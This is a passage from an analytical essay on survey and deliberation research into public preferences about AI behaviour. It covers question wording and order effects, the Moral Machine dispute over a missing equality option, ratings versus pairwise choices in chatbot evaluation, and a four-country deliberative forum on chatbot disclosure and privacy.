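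A more recent experiment changed how texts described AI and kept the questions the same. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed Americans between January and May 2026, before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles, and analyzed 815 responses. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read a version of the same articles that said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read about the systems that recommend films and products, one in humanlike terms and the other in neutral terms. Afterwards, participants ranked who was responsible when AI caused harm, and said whether humans might lose control of AI and whether they themselves would prefer an AI doctor to a human one.

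The humanlike language had little or no effect on these views. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. Bayes factors can therefore provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test may find nothing simply because it has too little data. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially. One reading session can therefore change people's answers, although in this experiment it took new content to do so. This result shows that the experiment could detect a large effect, but it is weaker evidence that it could detect a small one. Hou and colleagues also note that humanlike language might have an effect with repeated exposure over a long time.

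None of these experiments reworded a rule for how a chatbot should behave. Researchers could easily ask half a sample whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a machine, and the other half whether it should be allowed to leave this out. Some people might accept both, but we can't tell from evidence about whether AI needs careful management.

### Approving of a car and buying it

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people about self-driving cars that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice their own passenger. In one of the six online studies, 76% of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants approved of cars that would minimize deaths in this way and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that would protect its passengers whatever the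 harm to others.

The participants were answering two different questions, one about how cars in general should behave and the other about which car to own. Their answers are compatible, though self-interested, because each person is safest when everyone else's car spares pedestrians and their own car puts its passengers first. This result therefore doesn't prove that moral opinions about machines are unreliable, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

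The gap still matters to a company, since consulting people as citizens would lead it to build a different car than studying them as customers would. Anthis and colleagues argue that people would often want policy to follow their stated attitudes rather than their behavior. Their example is voters who back compulsory recycling even though few people recycle voluntarily. That argument doesn't work well for self-driving cars, because participants also disapproved of regulation that would force cars to minimize deaths, even though they had called that rule moral. Chatbots could raise the same conflict, for instance if people want candid chatbots for everyone and a flattering one for themselves.

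Changing a question's perspective doesn't always change the answers much. In one of their 2023 surveys, Anthis and colleagues asked about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 69.1% when the question presented the arguments in favor and 65.9% when it was framed from the critics' side. This is a stricter test than rewording, because the two versions give people different arguments to consider. By mid-2023 the pause had been in the news for weeks, and some respondents had probably already made up their minds.

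### Question order

The best-known evidence that question order affects moral judgments comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who gave trolley problems to professional philosophers and other people in 2012. In one version, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. People judged diverting the trolley more harshly if they had just considered pushing, presumably because they had condemned one killing and wanted to be consistent. Philosophers were no less susceptible than others. In a second study in 2015, order effects were just as large among participants who said they already had a stable opinion, and encouraging people to reflect before answering did not reduce the effects. A survey that poses a series of similar dilemmas about AI could easily produce the same effect.

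A small order effect could change the result where opinion is almost evenly split. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found some narrow preferences on AI policy. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were international or national. Each person chose between proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, with the three topics in random order. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preferences for government control and for international rules were roughly 3 points each.

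An order effect of 3 points, if there were one, could erase or double the preference for government control, but it would leave most of the preference for safety intact. Such an effect might arise if, for example, people who had just been thinking about autonomous weapons were more likely to favor government control of AI at work.

Researchers usually deal with order effects by randomizing the order, as Lundgren and Tallberg did. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether a chatbot should report a user who seems to be planning a crime. 450 say yes in either order, 350 say no in either order, and 200 say yes only if this question comes before one about privacy. So 65% say yes when the crime question comes first, and 45% when the privacy question does. If a coin toss decides the order for each person, about 55% say yes, and anyone who repeats the survey this way will also get about 55%.

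The 55% average is useful for comparing questions, because each question appears early and late equally often. But the answers of 200 people depended on the coin flip that set the order. Randomizing the order doesn't reveal what they would say without its influence, and there may be no such answer, since the question has to appear somewhere. Reporting the 65% and the 45% separately would give a company much more information, because it would show that the majority changes with the order. The average also hides a problem for a company that wants to fit a chatbot to each user, since a fifth of its users would get a setting that depended on the coin flip.

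Randomizing question order also can't remove the effect of which questions a survey includes. Anthis and colleagues ran two different questionnaires in 2023, both with questions in random order where feasible, and both included the same question about banning the development of sentient AI. Support was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in a supplement that dealt more with risks to humans. The widely quoted figure of 69% comes from the supplement. The 8-point gap between the questionnaires, which ran a few weeks apart, was about twice the rise in the main survey over 17 months, from 57.7% in 2021. Support for bans on robot-human hybrids and on AI-enhanced humans was also about 5 points higher in the supplement. Anthis and colleagues point out that the supplement's later date or chance could have contributed as well. But an 8-point gap is unlikely to arise by chance in samples of more than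 1,000, and the date seems a weak explanation for it, so the surrounding questions are a likely cause.

### Which answers moved

Answers changed most when people judged particular cases they had probably never considered, such as a technical request about a reactor or a decision by a system they knew only by name. Support for careful management and for a pause in AI development changed much less. A majority supported a ban on sentient AI in both questionnaires, but its size changed by 8 points, which suggests that surveys are better at showing which side most people are on than how many are on it. The steadier answers were also about AI in general, while a developer deciding what a chatbot should say about a reactor needs judgments about particular cases, which changed more.

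## Do ratings, rankings, forced choices and written answers show the same preferences?

Scores and direct choices agree well when the same person judges two chatbot replies side by side. Formats can disagree sharply when one leaves out an option that people want. In the clearest case, researchers asked whether a self-driving car should save men or women. When people had to pick one, 88% chose women, but in a comparable group that could also choose to treat both equally, 98% did.

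### From answers to preferences

Researchers infer preferences differently from each format. With ratings, they compare scores, so someone who gives reply A a 6 and reply B a 5 counts as preferring A. Scores can also show how much better one reply is, if people use the scale consistently. When people choose between two replies, they make the comparison themselves, and a ranking of four replies gives six of these comparisons. With written answers, a person or a program has to decide what the writer is asking for.

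A person can rate one reply higher than another but choose the lower-rated one when shown both. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend a friend $2,000. Reply A is short and kind, and advises lending only what the user can afford to lose. Reply B gives the same advice and suggests putting the terms in writing, but its tone is dry. A rater who reads A alone finds nothing wrong with it and gives it 6 out of 7. The same rater reads B alone, notices the tone and gives it 5. When shown both replies, the rater sees that A never mentions a written agreement and picks B. Missing advice is hard to notice without another reply for comparison, so the rater had information when choosing that was not apparent when rating each reply alone.

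### Scores and choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings with pairwise choices on 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They hired 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirteen scored single replies from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen picked the better reply in each pair or called the two equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers pooled the answers of three.

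The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, and most of these differences involved a tie. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that did the same tasks, the figure was 58%. The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.

| Result for a pair of replies | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and choices agreed | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| Scores and choices gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

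Ties are easy to produce on a seven-point scale, particularly when about 80% of the scores are above 4. Someone can give two replies a 6 and still like one of them better. The conflict is more serious when the two formats produce different winners. This happened in about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner, compared with the half expected by chance.

Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so these figures mix the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the pooled choices of three others, the two agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, the figures in the table give 63.1% agreement between formats. Switching from choices to scores therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching from one person to another.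 Pooled scores should be steadier than one person's choices, so the format may still have had some effect, but the 59.4% figure doesn't measure it.

In a third format, annotators saw both replies and scored each one. These scores disagreed with the separate scores for 58% of the pairs, so the conflict doesn't depend on whether people give a number or pick a winner. Seeing the replies together may matter more, as in the lending example, although new answers would differ somewhat even if the format stayed the same.

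The format people used to judge replies also affected which selection program looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one program on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each program then picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new instructions, and people compared the selected replies with those of an older OpenAI model. When people chose directly between replies, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without any selection, 39.2% with the score-trained program and 45.1% with the choice-trained program. When people scored the replies instead, the score-trained program raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.0 points and the choice-trained program raised it by 4.3.

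A company that tested with choices would therefore find the program trained on choices ahead by about 6 points, while one that tested with scores would see no real difference. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the 0.7-point lead under scoring is meaningless. The order of the two programs did not reverse.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same annotators scored two replies on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The gap between the helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one reply, which suggests that they noticed differences too small for the scale.

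The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how well the formats agree. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. An annotator who has just scored one reply higher may also feel obliged to choose it. Because everyone saw both replies before scoring, the study can't show what happens when people score replies separately.

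Direct choices may also magnify small differences in style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models acting as judges. The researchers took the reply a model had judged worse and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The model then switched to that reply in about 35% of direct choices but only 9% of comparisons based on scores. People may react differently. Scoring may also produce fewer switches because similar replies often get the same score.

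### The Moral Machine and the missing option

Leaving out a "tie" option usually hides only how close a choice was, but leaving out "neither" can hide what people want. The main test of this problem became the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. For example, the car might have to hit either three elderly people who are crossing legally or two children who are not. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) used about 40 million of these decisions from more than 2.3 million people.

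The scenarios varied in nine ways, including the victims' age, gender, fitness and social status. Conjoint analysis estimates how much each feature matters. For age, it subtracts the probability that people spare the old from the probability that they spare the young, averaging over the other features. Awad and colleagues found strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. They found weak preferences for saving women, fit people and pedestrians, and for not intervening. They also found a preference for saving people of higher status. Several preferences differed in strength between groups of countries.

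An average like this can come from groups with very different preferences. If 40% of people always save the young and the other 60% ignore age, and so save the young half the time, the young survive in 70% of the scenarios (40% plus half of 60%). The old survive in 30%, so the measured effect of age is 40 points. The effect would be the same if every person favored the young 70% of the time, even though most people in the first group don't want age to count at all.

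In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly divided 2,352 Americans and Britons into two groups and asked about one feature at a time, such as gender. The first group had to choose which people a self-driving car should save and which it should kill. The second group could also answer that the car should treat both equally. Of this group, 98% chose equal treatment for gender, and equal treatment was the most common answer on every feature except the number of lives.

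A second study, with 843 Americans, replaced the third option with one in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only things like the number of lives to one that also considered age, gender and status. This question was itself a forced choice, so someone who wanted cars to spare children but ignore social status had to accept or reject all the personal features together.

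Awad and colleagues replied that the first study's wording favored equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The study could have described the same policy as one in which the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that when the second study mentioned killing in the third option too, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower for half of the features. Some of that drop may be due to the sample, since the second study recruited from a different website and only in the United States.

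They also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with a slider for each feature and set it anywhere between, for example, always saving the young and always saving the old. The middle meant equal treatment. The results from 585,531 visitors supported the Moral Machine's finding on age and Bigman and Gray's finding on status.

| Feature | Moral Machine choices | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option | Moral Machine sliders |
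|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Weak preference for women | Ignore it: 97.9%, then 92.6% with the second wording | Equal treatment most common |
| Fitness | Weak preference for fit people | Ignore it: 88.8% with the second wording | Equal treatment most common |
| Social status | Preference for higher status | Ignore it: 84.7% with the second wording | Equal treatment most common |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | Treat equally: about 80% with the first wording | Strong preference for the young |
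| Obeying the law | Strong preference for the law-abiding | Spare the law-abiding: 53.1% with the second wording | Strong preference for the law-abiding |
| Number of lives | Strong preference for more lives | The only feature on which equality was not the most common answer | Strong preference for more lives |

The sliders are weaker evidence than their large sample suggests. Each one started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the 13 decisions, not in the middle. People tend to stay near a starting point, so some of the agreement between choices and sliders probably came from where the sliders started. Awad and colleagues stress that over 99% of these visitors moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-used one. They also show that the pattern is similar when each slider's results include only people who moved it. This excludes visitors who left the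 default alone, but it doesn't remove the default's influence on those who adjusted it a little.

Bigman and Gray established that the Moral Machine's choices can't show whether people want a car to take a personal feature into account. Their conclusion about gender, fitness and status held when the wording changed, and the slider results are consistent with it. They didn't establish the exact level of support for equality, which depends on how the option is worded. It is still unclear whether people want a car to consider age. Someone who slightly favors saving children could choose "treat equally" from three options and still move a slider a little toward the young, so both results may reflect the same slight preference in many people.

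Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted the car to ignore gender could have decided on other grounds. That may be why gender had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray's forced question gave people no other basis for choosing, and 88% chose women. These people may still have wanted equal treatment, because people can have a clear second choice when someone rules out their first. It would be a mistake to program a car with that second choice when the first is available.

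### What people write and what they reward

Written answers let people ask for things that a fixed set of options might leave out. Participants in PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot conversations described earlier, also wrote instructions for an ideal AI. The question invited them to explain how the AI's behavior should differ between, say, professional work and storytelling. Someone who picks one of two replies can't express a condition like that. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cautions that such short answers reflect what is "top of mind". A person who doesn't mention safety may take it for granted.

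PRISM also lets researchers compare several formats within the same people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether 1,396 participants gave higher scores to replies with the qualities they had rated as important in the survey before the conversations. The researchers measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. People who cared more about a quality gave almost no extra weight to the matching measure. The average difference was 0.09 points on PRISM's scale of 1 to 100, which could easily be chance.

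The mismatch between what people said they valued and how they rated replies came at least partly from the measures. The number of cautionary phrases in a reply, for example, had almost no relation to how safe participants thought it was. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each model was, the average effect rose to 0.93 points, which is still small but very unlikely to be chance. People who valued a quality tended to favor the models that others thought had it. A developer who measures safety by counting warnings would miss this and wrongly conclude that stated priorities are useless.

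Reply length had the strongest link to scores of any feature in the analysis, although the survey had not asked about it. Among replies to the same message, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote it. Participants may not have liked length for its own sake, since they also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative.

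Participants' written comments on the conversations revealed more about their preferences on length than their general priorities did. At least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed reply at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. These percentages are probably too low, because the automated rules that sorted the comments caught only about a fifth of such requests. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But comments had no detectable link to how much weight people gave length in the same conversation, which is odd if they were simply explaining the scores they had just given.

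Even where formats agree, knowing a person's stated views may not help a chatbot much. In Chen and colleagues' tests, information about the individual improved predictions of which reply the person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better general model of what everyone likes. They cite a similar result from *PRISM-X* (2026), which re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's data worked little better than training it on everyone's.

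### CoVal's rankings and criteria

OpenAI has tried to collect people's reasons along with their choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built with about 1,000 people from 19 countries, in the same study that supplied OpenAI's August 2025 survey on model behavior. Each participant saw up to 20 invented user requests on subjects where values matter, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each request, they ranked four possible replies, then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria.

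Language models filtered out unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues turned these into two kinds of rubric (a list of criteria for judging a reply). The full rubrics have about 15 criteria per request, some of which conflict. The core rubrics keep up to four highly rated, compatible criteria.

A request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal shows how rating individual criteria differs from ranking whole replies. One positively rated criterion is that the chatbot should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. These ratings may come from different people, or from people who like each idea in isolation. A single reply can hardly satisfy both criteria, so someone who ranks a reply with religious context against one without it has to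 choose between the two criteria. The core rubric contains neither.

To check the rubrics, OpenAI had 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, rank new replies to 140 of the requests. In individual comparisons, people preferred the reply with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When everyone's rankings were combined, the full rubrics matched the group's order for 75% of pairs and the core rubrics for 76%. Combining rankings averages out individual differences, so the higher match is little evidence that the rubrics capture any one person's reasons.

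On the original replies, the match with the combined ranking was only 61% for the full rubrics and 58% for the core ones, which is surprising because the same people had ranked those replies and rated the criteria straight afterward. Hitzig and colleagues say the two studies are hard to compare, since the original replies had a wider range of rubric scores. But they also found that rubrics predict choices better when scores are further apart, so the match should have been higher on the original replies. A more likely explanation is that the original replies expressed different points of view, on which people disagree. The new set consisted of the original favorite and two rewrites of it, one guided by the rubric and the other by general helpfulness. People may have found it easier to agree on whether a rewrite was an improvement.

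Because CoVal's rubrics pool everyone's views, we can't use CoVal to check whether each participant's criteria match their own ranking. The scores also depend on how the views are pooled. In the full rubrics, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If the average is the same, a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one rated only by the person who wrote it. Multiplying by the number of people instead would make it count 16 times as much, and ignoring the number would make the two count equally.

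Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that different requests, populations and ways of combining answers would lead to different rubrics and scores. They write that where participants are split, there may be "no single stable target" to predict under the chosen method.

### Interviews and budgets

Longer formats could capture more of people's reasoning, but they may change who answers. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compares interviews led by an AI system with a standard survey. Respondents rated the interview at least as highly as the survey on most points. Many would still prefer the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers, but people who had chosen to speak preferred the interview. Completion rates also differed between the formats. If some people give up on an interview but would finish a survey, the two formats could produce different results even if the format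 changed nobody's answers.

Researchers can also give people a budget of tokens to divide among several goals. Suppose one person divides 100 tokens between privacy and helpfulness 51 to 49, and another divides them 95 to 5. Both would pick privacy in a direct choice, so their answers would not show this difference. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes a study of health spending in which dividing a budget gave more detail about people's priorities but took more mental effort than choosing directly.

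People may also read a budget question as asking which qualities need improvement. Someone who considers truthfulness a chatbot's most important quality may give it no tokens because chatbots already seem truthful enough. The same person would give truthfulness the highest rating on an importance scale, and a developer could mistake the two answers for a contradiction.

### What a disagreement between formats can mean

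Random error can produce different answers in two formats even if both measure the same preference. Someone who goes against their usual choice 15% of the time will give conflicting answers in about 26% of repeated comparisons, by the same arithmetic as for the kidney choices. A similar rate of conflict between scores and choices would therefore not be evidence that the format affects answers. To find such an effect, researchers would have to ask the same people in both formats, repeat each format, and check whether answers conflict more often between formats than within them. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did this.

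Errors can't explain the equality result, because nearly everyone's answer in both groups fits a clear rule. Here the formats used different questions, one about what a car should do and the other about what it should do if it has to discriminate. A developer can resolve this kind of conflict by asking the question that matches the decision. For instance, if a chatbot could decline to take sides, the survey should include that option.

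A person may also have no single order of preference for the formats to measure. For example, someone might score three replies on accuracy, warmth and brevity, with 3 as the best score.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If the person adds up each reply's marks, all three tie. But if they compare two replies at a time and pick the one that is better on more qualities, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Answering more carefully wouldn't remove this cycle, because the person is already applying the rule perfectly.

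The same thing can happen in a group whose members each have a clear ranking. If a third of the public cares only about accuracy, a third only about warmth and a third only about brevity, two-thirds can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A company that tested A against B, and then the winner against C, would choose C, but it would choose A if it started with B against C.

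## How far do opinions about AI behavior move when people deliberate?

Most opinions about chatbot behavior move only a little when people spend a weekend discussing them. At the forum that Meta and Stanford University held in October 2023, participants' ratings shifted an average of about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with people who did not take part, though a few ratings shifted by around a point. On one question about privacy, the overall leaning of American and Spanish participants reversed.

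### A weekend of discussion in four countries

The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third of them said they were interested in joining an online discussion. Chang and colleagues report that the organizers invited 3,974 of these people to the forum and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 deliberated, and 1,108 of the controls completed the second survey. The forum followed the same procedure in all four countries, but each country had its own sample and held its discussions in its own language.

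Participants received briefing materials that listed arguments for and against each proposal. On October 28 and 29, they met in small groups by video. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had said nothing, and moved each group through the agenda. Each group also had to agree on questions for panels of competing experts, but it didn't have to reach a verdict on any proposal.

Before and after the event, people rated the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The agenda had 38 proposals, and Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on 36 items. One of those 36, about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine, used four options instead of the 0–10 scale.

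### One proposal, step by step

Opinions shifted most on whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the experience "even if the user is not informed". In Brazil, the participants' average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the controls' average rose by 0.09. The difference in differences is −1.15.

| | Participants before | Participants after | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference in differences |
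|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15* |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49* |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60* |

An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5% level.

German participants lowered their rating almost as much as Brazilian participants did, but the German control group, which didn't discuss anything, lowered its rating half as much as the German participants. The controls may have seen news about privacy, or the first survey may have started them thinking. Without the control group, the estimated effect of deliberation in Germany would have been twice as large.

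Before the weekend forum, 43.7% of American participants favored this use of past conversations and 35.7% opposed it. Afterward, 34.0% favored it and 51.8% opposed it. Among Spanish participants, support fell from 45% to 38% and opposition rose from 36% to 47%. Chang and colleagues report only average ratings for the controls, so we can't work out how much of this reversal would have happened without the forum.

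### How many opinions moved

Chang and colleagues compare 36 items in four countries and mark 30 of the 144 comparisons as significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about 7 of the 144 would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. Chang and colleagues describe ordinary t-tests and mention no correction for the number of comparisons. Up to a quarter of the 30 could therefore be false positives, and the significance markers don't show which ones.

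The ten results that passed the 1% threshold are more reliable, because chance would produce only one or two such results. Four of the ten also passed the 0.1% threshold: the Brazilian result above, a rise in German support for relying on sources from the user's own country, and two rises in Spanish support for using past conversations with the user's knowledge. The United States had four significant results out of 36, which is weak evidence that deliberation changed anything there, since chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. But one of the four American results was the fall in support for using past conversations without telling the user, which other countries also showed.

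T-tests also assume that each person's answers are independent, but people in the same small group hear the same arguments. Suppose the groups had ten members, and group membership accounted for 5% of the variation in how people's opinions changed. The variance of the participants' average would then be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, and its margin of error about 20% wider. Several results that only just reached significance would probably no longer be significant.

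The shifts were small, whether or not they were statistically significant. Only two of the 144 exceeded one point, and 22 exceeded half a point. The average shift of about 0.3 points overstates the typical effect, because random error moves ratings up or down even when opinions haven't changed. Judging by how large a shift had to be to reach significance, chance alone would produce an average shift of about 0.2 points.

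### Opinions that held

People's wish to keep chatbots out of romance changed little. Before deliberation, between 68% and 78% of participants in each country wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, and afterward between 73% and 78% did. Relative to the controls, the average rating rose slightly but not significantly in three countries. It fell significantly in Germany, by 0.43 points, but still ended at 7.94 out of 10.

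Opinions did not shift significantly in any country on 14 of the 36 items. People continued to support letting users control how predictable a chatbot is, making chatbots inoffensive by default, and personalizing replies with the user's permission.

The Stanford team argues that these unchanged opinions deserve as much attention as the shifts, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That argument is fair for the group's overall view but weaker for individuals, because Chang and colleagues don't report how many people changed their rating, and opposite changes cancel out in an average. The forum also had too few people to detect small shifts reliably, so a real change of a third of a point could easily look like no change.

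After the forum, no more than 5% of participants in any country thought it unnecessary for a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine. But opinions about how often it should do so changed. The share who wanted a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, as people came to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. A developer could rely much more safely on the support for disclosure than on the preferences about its frequency.

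### Forming a view or changing one

Fewer people answered "don't know" after the forum. The share of Germans who didn't know whether chatbots should be humanlike fell from 8.5% to 1.8%. Americans were most often unsure whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse other topics, and the share who didn't know fell from 23.5% to 12.9%.

Support for a proposal can rise without any of its opponents changing their minds, so the table below breaks down three of the larger changes, in percentage points.

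| Answer that gained | Gain | Change on the opposite side | Change in the middle | Change in "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: oppose using past conversations without telling the user | +14.3 | −11.4 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| United States: oppose the same proposal | +16.1 | −9.7 | +0.1 | −6.5 |
| Germany: chatbots meant for information should be predictable | +11.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −11.4 |

In Brazil, nearly all of the gain matches a loss of supporters. In Germany, it matches the fall in "don't know" answers, as Converse's account of non-attitudes would predict for people who form their first opinion at the event. These are net figures, so some individuals may have moved in other ways. Answering a survey a second time might also reduce "don't know" answers, and Chang and colleagues don't give these percentages for the controls, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from deliberating.

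### Whether the user knows

Adding a condition to a proposal changed ratings far more than a weekend of discussion did. Before deliberating, Germans gave an average rating of 2.76 to making chatbots as humanlike as possible "even if the user is not informed", and 5.91 to doing so if the user is informed. That 3.15-point gap is nearly three times the largest effect of deliberation in any country.

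| Average rating before deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike, user not informed | 3.94 | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| Humanlike, user informed | 6.14 | 5.91 | 5.38 | 5.56 |
| Use past conversations, user not informed | 5.08 | 4.14 | 5.04 | 5.11 |
| Use past conversations, user informed | 7.88 | 7.35 | 7.17 | 6.87 |

The condition changes the content, so this isn't a framing effect. The same participants rated both versions, and the contrast may have made the gap bigger than it would be if separate groups had each rated one. But the gap's size and consistency suggest that people cared about the condition before anyone briefed them.

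In a third version, participants rated whether chatbots should be humanlike, with no mention of what the user knows. The German average was 5.20, much closer to the rating for informed users than for uninformed users, and the other three countries showed the same pattern. Many people probably assumed that the user would know. If a company took the general answer as permission to build humanlike chatbots but didn't tell users what they were talking to, it would be doing something that most participants opposed.

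### Four runs of one procedure

Relative to the controls, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries, and support for using them when the user is informed and can delete the history rose in all four. Each change was significant in three countries. These two consistent results are the strongest evidence that deliberation moved opinion, because chance is much less likely to explain a shift in the same direction in four separate samples.

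Opinions shifted in the same direction in all four countries on 10 of the 36 items. If each direction were a coin toss, we would expect this on four or five. So the procedure seems to have some effects that carry over from one country to another, but on most items the four countries didn't all shift in the same direction.

In a few cases, opinions in different countries moved in opposite directions. One proposal was that chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organizations even where these conflict with local or national ones. Relative to the controls, support fell by 0.55 points in Brazil and rose by 0.49 in Spain, and both shifts were significant. Participants' support went from 7.49 to 6.77 in Brazil and from 5.97 to 6.28 in Spain, which brought the two countries closer together. We might expect this if Brazilians heard new objections and Spaniards heard new arguments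 in favor. However, deliberation didn't generally make the countries more alike. On the use of past conversations without telling the user, the gap between the highest and lowest country was about one point both before and after.

Spanish participants' ratings also rose relative to the controls on 29 of the 36 items, and ten of their eleven significant shifts were increases. Some of these increases may reflect real persuasion, but people who enjoy an event may also become more willing to agree with whatever its organizers propose. The decline in support for secretly using past conversations stands out more in Spain because it went against this trend.

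### Did deliberation cause the shifts?

Chang and colleagues attribute the significant differences in differences to participation in the forum. This is only justified if participants and controls would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is more plausible because people in both groups had expressed interest. But participants had to give up a weekend, whereas controls only had to fill in another questionnaire, and 38.9% of the people invited to the forum took part, compared with 73.8% of the controls. Chang and colleagues also don't say that the organizers assigned people to the two groups at random.

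A difference in differences removes the effect of any fixed gap between the groups. If participants always care more about privacy than controls do, the gap appears in both surveys and cancels out. It doesn't remove a difference in how the groups were already changing. People curious enough to spend a weekend at a forum on chatbots may also follow the news about them more closely. If this alone would have lowered their rating of a proposal by 0.3 points more than the controls', those 0.3 points would be counted as an effect of the forum.

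The organizers could have dealt with this by assigning people at random and surveying everyone they invited, including those who stayed away. Suppose the average rating among all Brazilian invitees fell by 0.36 points more than the average among controls. Only 31.7% of these invitees attended, and the invitation presumably had no effect on the rest. The effect on those who attended would then be 0.36 ÷ 0.317, or about 1.1 points. This calculation doesn't assume that people who attend resemble people who don't. But the organizers sent the second survey only to controls and to invitees who attended.

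Before the forum, participants' and controls' ratings differed significantly on only three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, about as many as chance would produce. In Germany, they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals. Chang and colleagues note that the gaps were small and that both groups were on the same side of the scale, but the gaps were large compared with the shifts the forum was meant to measure.

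They could also create shifts that have nothing to do with deliberation. If a group's rating is unusually high or low partly by chance, it will tend to move back toward the average the next time, which is called regression to the mean. The largest German shift, on relying on sources from the user's own country, looks like an example. The controls started at 6.02 and fell to 5.49, while the participants started at 5.32 and rose to 5.80. More than half of the 1.01-point effect came from the controls, who hadn't deliberated.

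Five of the eight significant German shifts were on proposals where the groups had differed beforehand, and all five narrowed or reversed the gap. For example, support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship declined among participants, who started 0.64 points above the controls and ended 0.21 above them. Regression to the mean may not explain all of this, because it would not shrink any part of a gap that reflected a real difference between the groups. But the German results are much less convincing than the Brazilian result on past conversations, where participants started below the controls and moved further away.

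### What might have changed people's minds

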